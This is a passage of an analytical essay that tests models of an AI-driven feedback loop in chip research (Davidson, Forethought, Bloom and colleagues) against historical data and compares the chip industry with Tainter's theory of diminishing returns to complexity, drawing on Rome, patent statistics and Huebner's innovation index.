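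The derivation assumes, among other things, that a company keeps the same number of computers per project and replaces them with better ones, so that researchers' computing power grows in line with chip density. In reality, companies also bought more computers, and Bloom and colleagues count that spending as research effort. If the number of computers grew at the same 6.8% rate as the number of people, the left-hand side simplifies to β/λ − s. This still equals 0.19, so the loop was below the threshold in that case too.

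The derivation also treats s as constant, although design software took over more of the work during those decades. If this automation made researchers more productive and progress still did not speed up, the difficulty must have grown even faster than the formula implies.

The most doubtful assumption is that computing can replace people without limit. In this formula, a company with very few engineers can make up for the shortage with enough computers.

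The loop may not stay below the threshold, because s can rise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, but they argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it does in producing the next generation.

### Davidson's compute-centric report

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was an early attempt to simulate the loop with estimated numbers. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In the model, AI improves through better software, cheaper computing and higher spending, and then speeds up research on software and hardware.

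For hardware, Davidson used an r of about 5. Cumulative R&D spending had been growing by about 5% a year. Davidson expected annual spending to grow by about 17% a year once companies recognised AI's economic potential, which would eventually raise the growth of price-performance to 85% a year. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier research, so its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. Price-performance would therefore double only about every three years at first.

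In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the step from 20% to 100% of tasks took about 12 years without help from AI in research or the wider economy, and about five years with it. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the median was 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 years for those in software and hardware research. Research took longer because AI had often automated much of it before the starting point.

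The report put the median date for full automation at 2043. Its forecasts predate the recent rapid automation of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But most of that work is software, so the increase does not show that AI has taken over a similar share of chip research.

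### Forethought's three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, divides the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, and so improves the chips that existing factories can make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and do the mining and transport that supply them.

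| Loop | Main delay | Returns (r) | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Above 1 | 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation. They refer to progress after AI has taken over all the relevant work, when growth accelerates if r is above 1, which is the earlier condition with s set to 1.

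The estimate of 4 for chip technology comes from the 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues. They start from an r of 3 for human work alone, which is 60% of the value for all research inputs. They double this to 6 because AI developers can use better chips both to run more copies of a model and to train a more capable one. They then lower it to about 4 to allow for falling returns, and say it could be somewhat lower if experts are right about limits to the current technology.

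The doubling is the weakest step. It relies on Davidson's earlier estimate that a training run twice as large makes a model at least twice as productive for the same amount of computing. Without that step, r is at most 3, still well above 1. Replacing the starting value of 5 with *GATE*'s 1.8, and keeping the same 60% share for intellectual work, lowers r to about 1.1. The conclusion that r exceeds 1 therefore holds across most of the published range, but at the lower end a small error could overturn it.

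The loops also reinforce each other, because better software and better chips both enlarge the AI workforce that does the research. Davidson and his co-authors therefore add the loops' values of r. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops.

Over a few years, a loop with high returns can matter less than a faster one. Chan and colleagues use recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r in three fields of AI research, although in two of the fields the uncertainty range includes values below 1. They calculate that if the central values held and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half after full automation. Hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so the software loop could run many times before the chip loop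 ran once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software.

### The software-hardware model

Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden developed the mathematics behind these estimates with Davidson and Anton Korinek. In their model, the amount of AI labour is the quality of software multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip. AI labour replaces people in some share of the tasks in each sector, and economic output pays for more chips. The slides that Davidson and colleagues presented in April 2025 give this condition for explosive growth:

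*0.5f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5f_h > 1*

Each f is the share of human work that AI takes over: f_h in hardware research, f_S in software research, f_Y in producing goods and services, and f_A in all other research. If AI takes over work only in hardware research, the condition becomes 5f_h > 1, so AI must again take over more than a fifth of the work. Hardware has the largest coefficient because the model uses an r of 5 for chips and 0.32 for technology in general.

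Automating a tenth of chip research would contribute 0.5 to the sum, as much as automating all other research. The result depends heavily on this one estimate of hardware returns. With an r of 2, AI would have to automate half of hardware research for that sector to reach the threshold alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the model to any number of research sectors. In this version, technology in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

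In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 2025 coefficients help to explain why so little automation outside software is enough:

*0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05 + 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.325*

In this version of the model, software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, the borderline case. Hardware research adds 0.25 of the remaining 0.325, which makes the case explosive, even though AI does only a twentieth of that research.

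### Tasks that computers cannot take over

In the formula for research effort, people and computers can always replace each other, so unlimited computing gives unlimited effort even if s is small. The April 2025 slides list this as something the model leaves out and show an alternative, in which K is the amount of computing:

*effort = (L^ρ + K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero*

Here people and computers do different tasks, and research needs both. If the number of people is fixed, research effort cannot rise above L, even with unlimited computing. The backlog of circuits waiting for engineers to check them is an example of this limit.

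Davidson's 2023 report includes such bottlenecks. If AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). Large numbers of AI systems can also do their tasks much more thoroughly, but Davidson's best guess is that the total gain cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1−x)³.

| Share of tasks that AI takes over | Smallest gain in effort | Largest gain in effort |
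|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

With such bottlenecks, if AI takes over a fifth of the work, research effort at most doubles, and growth then fades as it would with a fixed staff. Progress continues only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

Davidson and colleagues (2026) find in their model that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point indirect, because nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

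AI could keep Moore's law going for some time without causing explosive growth, because keeping growth steady is much easier than making it explode. To replace the 6.8% yearly growth in research effort without hiring more people, AI would have to shrink the share of tasks left to people by 2.3% a year (halving it every 30 years) if each step brings the largest gain, and by 6.8% a year (halving it every 10 years) if each step brings the smallest. This automation would have to come on top of the pace the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014.

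### Experiments that need equipment

Chip research also needs clean rooms, test wafers and machines, which more reasoning cannot replace. Davidson's 2023 model assigns a fixed share of research tasks to equipment. With unlimited AI and no additional equipment, hardware research would run at most about 100 times faster, a limit Davidson calls a wild guess. Under the same assumption, the output of the whole economy could rise at most about sixfold, so the model treats hardware research as far less dependent on physical capital than most other work.

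This is reasonable for circuit design, which engineers do mostly on computers, but less so for new transistors and materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Chip research includes both kinds of work, so a single limit of 100 on how much AI could speed it up is probably too low for parts of circuit design and too high for the development of a new manufacturing process.

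Forethought gives further reasons to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Chip experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so developers have little of it to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied than in software research, and physical experiments take longer than computer tests to show whether an idea works. These obstacles would delay the start of the loop but would not necessarily weaken it once AI could do the work.

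### Delays in manufacture and construction

The simple equation assumes that engineers can use a better chip as soon as it is invented, but a factory has to make the chip first. "Time to build" is also on the list of factors that the April 2025 slides leave out.

A fixed delay removes the infinite result, because research effort on any date depends on chips that already existed some time earlier, but progress still accelerates. Suppose AI takes over all chip research when chips are doubling every two years, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2. The next ten doublings would have taken twenty years at the old pace. They now take about six and a half years if new chips take two years to reach the researchers, and just over three and a half years if there is no delay.

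A delay of a few years would therefore roughly double the time, and a longer delay would add more. An improvement that needs new lithography machines can take far longer than two years to reach factories.

Forethought replies that chip technology can advance faster than its slowest part. Factories can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia immediately, whereas ASML's improved machines must first be built and installed. Basic materials science can take longer still, but Forethought considers it a smaller source of progress than chip design and ASML's research. Forethought also expects AI to find ways to shorten the delays.

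The first part of this reply is stronger over a few years than over a few decades. Designers can improve chips for a while without new manufacturing technology, but much of their recent gain came from changes they can make only once. Further progress will then depend more on the slow parts of chip development, where no one has yet measured the effect of AI.

Forethought compares factories to fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and the total computation their brains perform, in days. This shows that physics allows some kind of computing equipment to multiply very fast. Forethought concedes that a fly's brain cannot run different kinds of software, and that a flexible chip may take longer to make. The comparison also does not show how to get from today's factories, which take years to build, to anything that can double in days.

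### Using r far outside the range of past data

The estimate of r comes from a period when research effort grew by 6.8% a year, but the models apply it to increases many times larger. If AI raised the chip industry's research effort 100-fold overnight, the most that Davidson's equipment limit allows, the effect would depend mainly on λ, which describes how well many researchers can work at the same time. The first two rows below use an r of about 5, and the last uses *GATE*'s values. All three start from 35% growth and ignore delays.

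| λ | Effect of 100 times the effort on growth at first | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times faster | 15 |
| 0.75 | 32 times faster | 9 to 10 |
| 0.14 | 1.9 times faster | About 1 |

Fifteen doublings in one year would equal about 30 years of Moore's law. Current transistors probably have fewer than eight doublings of energy efficiency left, so chips would reach that limit within months. The historical record cannot show which row is right, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Pairs of values with the same ratio fit the past equally well but give very different results for a sudden jump.

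Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why limits on parallel research matter. The conventional model of AI research uses past growth rates to predict whether the feedback loop will explode. In that model, if algorithms have improved faster than the research behind them has grown, this suggests that returns are high enough for an explosion. But if only so many researchers can work on a problem at once, millions of AI systems may achieve much less than the past trend suggests.

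Some people who use these models share this concern. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, note that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. They add that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that physical equipment has a limited speed. Chip density grew much faster, so data on chips extend the range of growth rates tested for technology, but not for research effort.

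The value of r may also fall as chips approach their limits. The April 2025 slides find no sign that returns declined over the history of Moore's law. This supports using the average for the years near the end of the data, but much less so for the next several doublings, where current transistors come close to their estimated limit. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

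The best historical example of a loop above the threshold is human population growth, cited by Davidson and colleagues. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion by 2000. More people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it. The acceleration ended in the second half of the twentieth century, when families chose to have fewer children although food production was still rising. The loop had depended on people using extra output to support a larger population, just as a chip loop would depend on companies using their extra computing power to research better chips.

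## Tainter's theory of complexity compared with the chip record

The chip industry fits the first part of Tainter's theory, in which each new solution takes more effort than the last. It has not reached the second part, in which extra complexity brings no benefit or does harm. The ancient states Tainter studied also had no close parallel to the feedback loop between computers and chip design, because their soldiers and officials did not get cheaper as the state grew.

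### How returns fall and then become negative

Tainter's idea of complexity includes a society's specialised parts and roles, and the rules that constrain people's behaviour. He argues that people dislike complexity because of its cost but accept it because it solves problems. A state threatened with invasion might recruit soldiers, then tax collectors to fund them and clerks to keep the accounts. It still has to support all these people after the danger has passed.

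Societies use the easiest solutions first, so later ones bring less for the same effort. One of Tainter's examples is American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910, when farmers extended milking into the winter and improved feeding and sanitation. Milk per cow rose by 50%, while output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. Labour per cow must therefore have risen by about 82% (1.5/0.825 = 1.82), and the extra labour produced about 61% as much milk per hour as the original labour.

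Returns can fall much further than this. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the shape of Tainter's curve.

| Units of complexity | Total benefit | Benefit of the last ten units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 150 | 50 |
| 30 | 160 | 10 |
| 40 | 150 | −10 |

If every ten units of complexity cost 20, going from 20 to 30 units costs more than it adds, although the total benefit still rises. Going from 30 to 40 units lowers the total benefit. A society at 40 units could lose half its complexity and keep the same benefit at half the cost. Tainter therefore treats collapse as partly an economic decision, in which people stop supporting institutions that cost more than they provide. Such a society also has few reserves for the next war or bad harvest.

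### Rome's conquests and their upkeep

*The Collapse of Complex Societies* examines three cases in detail: the Maya cities, the Chaco Canyon settlements in what is now New Mexico, and the Western Roman Empire. Rome grew by conquest, which at first paid for itself. In 167 BC Rome seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped collecting direct taxes from its citizens in Italy. Treasure from one conquest helped pay for the next, but each treasury could be seized only once, and Rome had to pay its garrisons and officials every year.

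Under the emperors, few rich neighbours remained to conquer, and the state came to depend on taxes from farming. Emperors who needed more money put less silver in the coins. Nero began doing this in AD 64, and by the late 260s the main silver coin contained only a few per cent silver. From 284 Diocletian and his successors responded to decades of invasion and civil war with a larger army, more officials and heavier taxes. This spending preserved the empire but added little to what its people already had. Some farmers abandoned their land because they could not pay the taxes, which reduced revenue. The last emperor in Italy lost power in 476.

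The eastern half of the empire had similar institutions and outlasted the west by nearly a thousand years, so high costs alone do not determine when a state collapses. In the seventh century, after losing its richest provinces, the eastern empire cut soldiers' pay and settled them on land that could support them. Tainter calls this resiliency through simplification. An essay on the website Resilience argues that voluntary simplification is also the best option for industrial societies, but Tainter doubts this.

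The curve is a plausible explanation of Rome's history, but it cannot be tested against that history because nobody can measure the total benefit that Romans received from their institutions.

### How new energy can restore returns

A society can also keep becoming more complex if it finds more energy to support that complexity. Taylor and Tainter (2016), in *The Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity*, give fossil fuels as the main example. A person needs 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories of food a day. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s at about 230,000 kilocalories a day, roughly a hundred times as much.

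The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen called inventions that create such a surplus "Promethean". *Energy, urbanization, and complexity* (Menegat, 2024) reports that Georgescu-Roegen recognised only two viable ones in history, the first being the mastery of fire. Most inventions use an existing surplus without creating a new one.

The relief is temporary because people use the best sources of the new energy first. Tainter's lecture slides, *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, give the energy that US oil and gas producers obtained for each unit they used. The ratio was 100 in the 1940s, 23 in the 1970s and 15 more recently. For tar sands it is only 1.5. Returns on energy can fall for decades before the rest of society notices, because producers use 1% of the energy they extract at a ratio of 100 and still only about 7% at 15. At 1.5 they use two-thirds.

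So far, technology has more than made up for depletion. In *Depletion vs. Innovation*, Tainter (2017) cites a finding that commodity prices fell by about 1% a year after inflation between 1862 and 1999, or about three-quarters in total. Tainter does not dispute this record, but asks whether innovation can stay this productive.

### Patents per inventor

*Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) tested this with US patent records. It concluded that the usual optimism about innovation may be unwarranted, because teams had grown and the number of patents per inventor had fallen. Gilbert reports in *The End of Invention?* that Tainter and colleagues later found the same pattern in three million patents from the United States and other countries. Tainter's slides present the decline for older industries, drugs and chemicals, energy, information technology,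 and nanotechnology and biotechnology. He concludes that, barring unforeseen developments, innovation is on the way to becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable".

Larger teams account for much of the decline. The average US patent listed 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of the 1990s. If each inventor's name appears on as many patents as before, this change alone reduces patents per inventor by 24%. PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality* puts the average at 3.2 inventors in 2025, which would make the reduction 47%.

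This calculation treats all patents as equal, but a three-person team's patent might contain more than a single inventor's, and might also differ in kind. Knowledge Lab, a research group, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams more often disrupt a field, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Larger teams may therefore partly reflect a change in the type of work.

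Patents per inventor in information technology fell while Moore's law continued, so patents are a poor measure of how fast a technology advances.

The best evidence against Tainter's patent results comes from Fort and colleagues, who found that patents per unit of research spending rose among US firms as a whole. They found a decline among publicly listed companies, as earlier researchers had. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, so studies that concentrate on manufacturers miss most recent breakthroughs.

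Fort and colleagues also estimate something close to Tainter's marginal return. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and about 4.8% in the 2010s. An extra dollar thus produced 26% as many patents as the average dollar in the earlier period and 48% as many in the later one. Firms had diminishing returns in both periods, but the returns did not get worse. The estimates are not causal, and many useful ideas never become patents, so they are not conclusive. But they do show that a fall in patents per inventor is weak evidence of falling returns to research spending.

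### Huebner's limit to innovation

The physicist Jonathan Huebner made a more precise version of the same pessimistic argument in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took a published list of important events in science and technology, 7,198 of which date from after the Dark Ages, and divided the number of events in each year by the world's population. He reasoned that if technology has no limit, this rate should grow exponentially, because each invention gives people more to build on. If technology has a limit, the rate should rise and then fall in a bell curve.

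Huebner fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, to the years from 1453 to 2003. It peaks in 1873. He then calculated the level of technology as:

*level = innovations up to that year / innovations over all time on the fitted curve*

The result was 85% of the limit in 2004, with forecasts of 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. This limit is economic, like the one that keeps anyone from digging a canal across the United States, and is unrelated to the physical limits of computing.

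Huebner's second measure, patents granted to US residents divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. Both measures divide by the whole population, not the number of researchers or technical workers. World population grew 3.8-fold in the twentieth century, so innovation had to grow as much to keep the worldwide rate steady. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth.

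Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes the trend as a fall in the share of the world's population that produces innovations. If population grows fastest in countries with little research, innovation per person declines even if each innovator achieves as much as before. Huebner anticipated this objection and included the US patent series partly to answer it.

The futurist John Smart challenged the patent series, pointing out that with newer data, patents per person had climbed back to 95% of their peak (Bailey 2005, *Creative Accounting*). He also argued that lists of events miss progress inside familiar products. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under the bonnet is very different. Chips show this problem well, since a list may include the first microprocessor but leave out most of the doublings that followed.

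In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Smart accepts Huebner's findings, with the reservation that innovation is passing from people to machines and so becoming harder to see. Huebner himself suggests that the limit may lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and names artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again.

Huebner's list may also be biased in either direction. Historians may not yet recognise which recent inventions are important, and this would make the latest decades look less inventive than they were. But the list also has 37 entries for space shuttle missions, and Huebner argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 study that compared his index with Charles Murray's separate figures on human accomplishment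 and found a correlation of 0.865. This suggests that the trend is not peculiar to one list, although historians with the same views on what is important may produce similar lists.

Patent counts are also a flawed measure, partly because patent law changed a great deal over the period. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, add that invention came to need more capital and training in the early twentieth century, which made it harder for creative people to work as inventors and lowered patenting per person. If so, the 1916 peak partly reflects who could afford to invent. Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, objects more generally that patent totals measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances.

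### Judging the forecast for 2018

Huebner's forecast that technology would reach 90% of its limit in 2018 implies numbers that someone could check, although no one can observe the limit itself, which exists only as part of the fitted curve. The curve rises from about 2% of the limit in 1452 to about 85% in 2003, so the 7,198 events between those years make up about 83% of all innovations, and the total is about 8,700. Moving from 85% to 90% would take about 430 important developments in 14 years, or 31 a year. After 2018, only about 870 more would ever occur.

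In 2024, the curve also falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people. With about eight billion people, that is about 24 events a year worldwide. To test this prediction, historians would have to extend the original list using the same standard of importance.

The patent series is easier to check. PatentWorld counts about 77,000 US patents with a single inventor in 2024. If these were about 23% of the total, as in 2025, the United States granted around 335,000 patents. US residents receive a little under half of them, and a 45% share would be about 440 patents per million residents, compared with a peak of less than 400 on Huebner's chart. Patents per person have therefore probably passed the 1916 record, which contradicts the bell curve Huebner saw in them. This doesn't prove that innovation has accelerated, for the same reasons that the earlier decline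 was unreliable evidence of a slowdown.

### The burden of knowledge

Tainter's theory explains why solutions become more expensive but gives little detail about the people who look for them. Benjamin Jones (2005) supplies a mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) Inventors must learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study for longer or learn a narrower field, and narrower specialists need to work in larger teams.

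In Jones's model, the amount an inventor learns is the breadth of the inventor's field multiplied by the depth of knowledge in it. If depth doubles and the inventor learns the same amount, breadth halves, so more ideas require knowledge that the inventor lacks. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, as Federico Faggin did.

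Jones tested the model on patents from 1975 to 1999, for which he found the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

| Measure | Change per decade |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | +17% |
| Age at first patent | +0.6 to 0.7 years |
| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in another field | −6% |

Team size grew in all 36 fields he examined. Patents that built on more earlier patents also had larger teams, as the model predicts. The time between an inventor's patents showed no clear trend and became shorter in 19 of the fields, so individual inventors were apparently not slowing down, even though each invention needed more of them.

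Team size has continued to increase, but at a slightly lower rate. It grew from 1.7 inventors in 1976 to 3.2 in 2025, or about 14% per decade.

Jones allows that a new idea can replace or simplify older ones, leaving the next generation less to learn. Chip design has many such simplifications. RTL code, for example, spares engineers from having to know how each transistor works. The burden also arises because people cannot inherit knowledge as they inherit property, but a company can copy software or a trained AI model without teaching it again. If AI can do the research, this part of the burden becomes much lighter, although experiments and manufacturing would still take time.

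Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a related argument about science. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their claim that deeper study of natural systems typically requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen called this the complexity brake. According to AI Impacts, Allen thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

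The same passage contrasts the brain, where evolution shaped every structure for a particular purpose, with a computer's billions of identical transistors. The brake should therefore be weaker in chip design, where engineers can choose to repeat simple parts. It applies more strongly to new materials and manufacturing processes, which researchers must study like any other part of nature.

### Complex products that are harder to complete

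Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, model both the benefit and the cost of complexity. A product with more elements can be better when everything works, but it also has more points at which something can go wrong. Its quality is:

*quality = best possible quality × quality of the weakest point*

The quality of each point is a random number between 0 and 1. With M points, the weakest averages 1/(M + 1). Complexity therefore speeds up growth only if the best possible quality rises by a larger percentage than the number of points.

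Suppose a watchmaker has to adjust every part of a watch and also align it with every other part. A watch with N parts then has this many points of failure:

*M = N + N(N − 1)/2*

In a watch, ten parts give 55 points and twenty give 210. Average quality falls unless a perfect twenty-part watch is at least 3.8 times as good as a perfect ten-part one.

Designers can avoid much of this cost by dividing a product into modules. With 100 parts and no modules, the watch has 5,050 points of failure. With 20 modules of five parts each, it has only 490, because the watchmaker aligns the parts within each module and then the modules with each other. Chip designers similarly reuse blocks and copy identical cores. These methods account for most of the estimated 300-fold saving in design cost.

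A new principle can also make a product simpler. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare a 600-horsepower propeller engine, whose patent shows 196 labelled parts, with Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine, which has about 50 parts and produced 2,187 horsepower. This simplification did not bring the losses that followed simplification in the Byzantine case.

One suggested explanation for the success of Moore's law despite growing complexity is a model in which exponential gains in quality outrun the growth in points of failure. That model requires quality to grow exponentially with the number of elements. However, Moore's law describes exponential growth over time, and doubling the number of transistors roughly doubles a chip's performance at best. Modular design is a better explanation because, if designers can keep most blocks from affecting each other, the number of points of failure grows only in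 proportion to the size of the chip. The model also cannot be used to predict whether this success will continue, because it does not estimate how often a new chip allows designers to keep blocks separate.

### The comparison with chips

| | Tainter's societies | Chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Labour and energy for institutions, including upkeep | Research, design software and factories |
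| Return | Food, security and other solutions to problems | More computing per chip or per dollar |
| Trend in returns | Falling, and eventually negative | Falling for each doubling, but still positive |
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers, with little choice | Customers and investors |
| Cost of solving problems | Rises as the society adds specialists | Also rises, although computing gets cheaper |

An important difference in the first row is what happens when expansion stops. A Roman emperor who stopped expanding the army still had to pay his existing soldiers, while a chip company that stops developing smaller transistors can keep making the ones it already understands. GlobalFoundries did this after it gave up its work on "7 nm" chips. The chip industry also has upkeep, because factories wear out and experienced engineers retire. But if the next generation is not worth its cost, companies can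 stay at the present one, and progress levels off without a collapse.

Whether returns have fallen depends on the unit, as in the dispute over how to count ideas. The research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip has risen, but the research needed per added transistor has fallen. Tainter's theory concerns the benefit to people, which lies between these two measures. Buyers' rising spending on AI chips suggests they still expect further doublings to be valuable.

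Some of Tainter's own measures have a similar problem. He tracks the productivity of US health care from 1930 to 1982 by dividing life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. A country that doubled this share would have to double life expectancy to keep the ratio steady. The ratio is also an average, so it does not measure what the last dollar achieved.

No measure in the chip record shows negative returns like those in the invented table above, where more complexity lowers the total benefit. The cost per transistor comes closest, since by some estimates it has risen since 2011, but the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has kept growing.

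How soon investment stops depends partly on who is paying. Roman farmers could avoid paying for the army only by abandoning their land, whereas a data-centre company can keep its old chips for another year if new ones are too expensive. Falling returns should therefore reduce investment in chips long before the returns become negative, although investors may misjudge demand for some years. The chip industry is more fragile than Rome in one respect, because it depends on so few manufacturers and customers.

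Tainter's slides include a case in which the buyer did cut back. The US Air Force bought more than 700 B-52 bombers but only 21 of the much later and more expensive B-2, so it had to spread the development cost over far fewer aircraft. Chip development costs also rose, but so did sales, and each customer paid only a small part of the total. If sales stopped growing, the chip industry would start to face the same problem as the bomber programme.

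The analogy is strongest in explaining how progress can hide falling returns. Tainter argues that progress seems to continue because research has become so large. The chip record from 1971 to 2014 fits this description, since density grew steadily while research effort rose 18-fold. Engineers also used the easier improvements first, such as lower voltages and circuits specialised for AI.

Chips may be an exception within an economy that fits Tainter's theory better. P2P Foundation's *Impact of Resource Depletion on the Economy* summarises a study of productivity data from 1750 to 2015, which found that the computing revolution did not reverse the decline that followed the previous industrial revolution. Menegat likewise sees a single S-shaped wave of innovation over the past two centuries. Estimated returns to research are also much lower for the US economy than for chips. However, economy-wide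 productivity also depends on regulation, competition and much else, and the study's data end before the recent growth of AI.

### Whether design software is added complexity

The last row of the table is the best argument against applying Tainter's theory to chips. Chip companies use their product to design the next one, whereas Roman clerks did not make it cheaper to train more clerks. But a feedback loop alone does not exempt a system from the theory. Taylor and Tainter describe a loop in which more energy supports a larger population, which needs a more complex society, which needs more energy. In their account, past societies collapsed under the pressure of such growth. The chip loop was too weak to sustain progress by itself from 1971 to 2014.

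Tainter would probably also answer that design software is itself added complexity, though this is inferred from his general theory and he is not known to have said it. Under his definition, a new tool counts as complexity if it brings new specialists, rules and organisation. Design software brings all of these. Chip companies need people and computers to run it, and a growing number of engineers to check the results. AI agents would add further layers, such as separate tests that the agents cannot change.

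The answer is correct as a description, but adding complexity is a good investment if it saves more than it costs. The ITRS estimated that between 1990 and 2001 the yearly cost of an engineer with software rose 1.6-fold, while the number of gates an engineer could design rose 23-fold. These figures are doubtful, but even if they overstate the gain fourfold, the tools and methods were worth their price.

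The software also hides complexity from most of its users. Thousands of engineers can use a layout program that a much smaller group understands, so a company pays for that knowledge through a licence instead of training every engineer in it. Under Tainter's theory, the cost of complexity is the whole cost to society, including the smaller group's work, but the cost per chip can still fall as more companies use the same program.

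The total cost of a doubling is therefore a fairer test than the number of tools or specialists. Bloom and colleagues, who include spending on design software and computers, found that this cost kept rising. AI would break the pattern if it reduced the combined cost of engineers, software, computing and experiments for each doubling. If companies only moved their spending from engineers to AI and the specialists who check its work, returns would keep falling.
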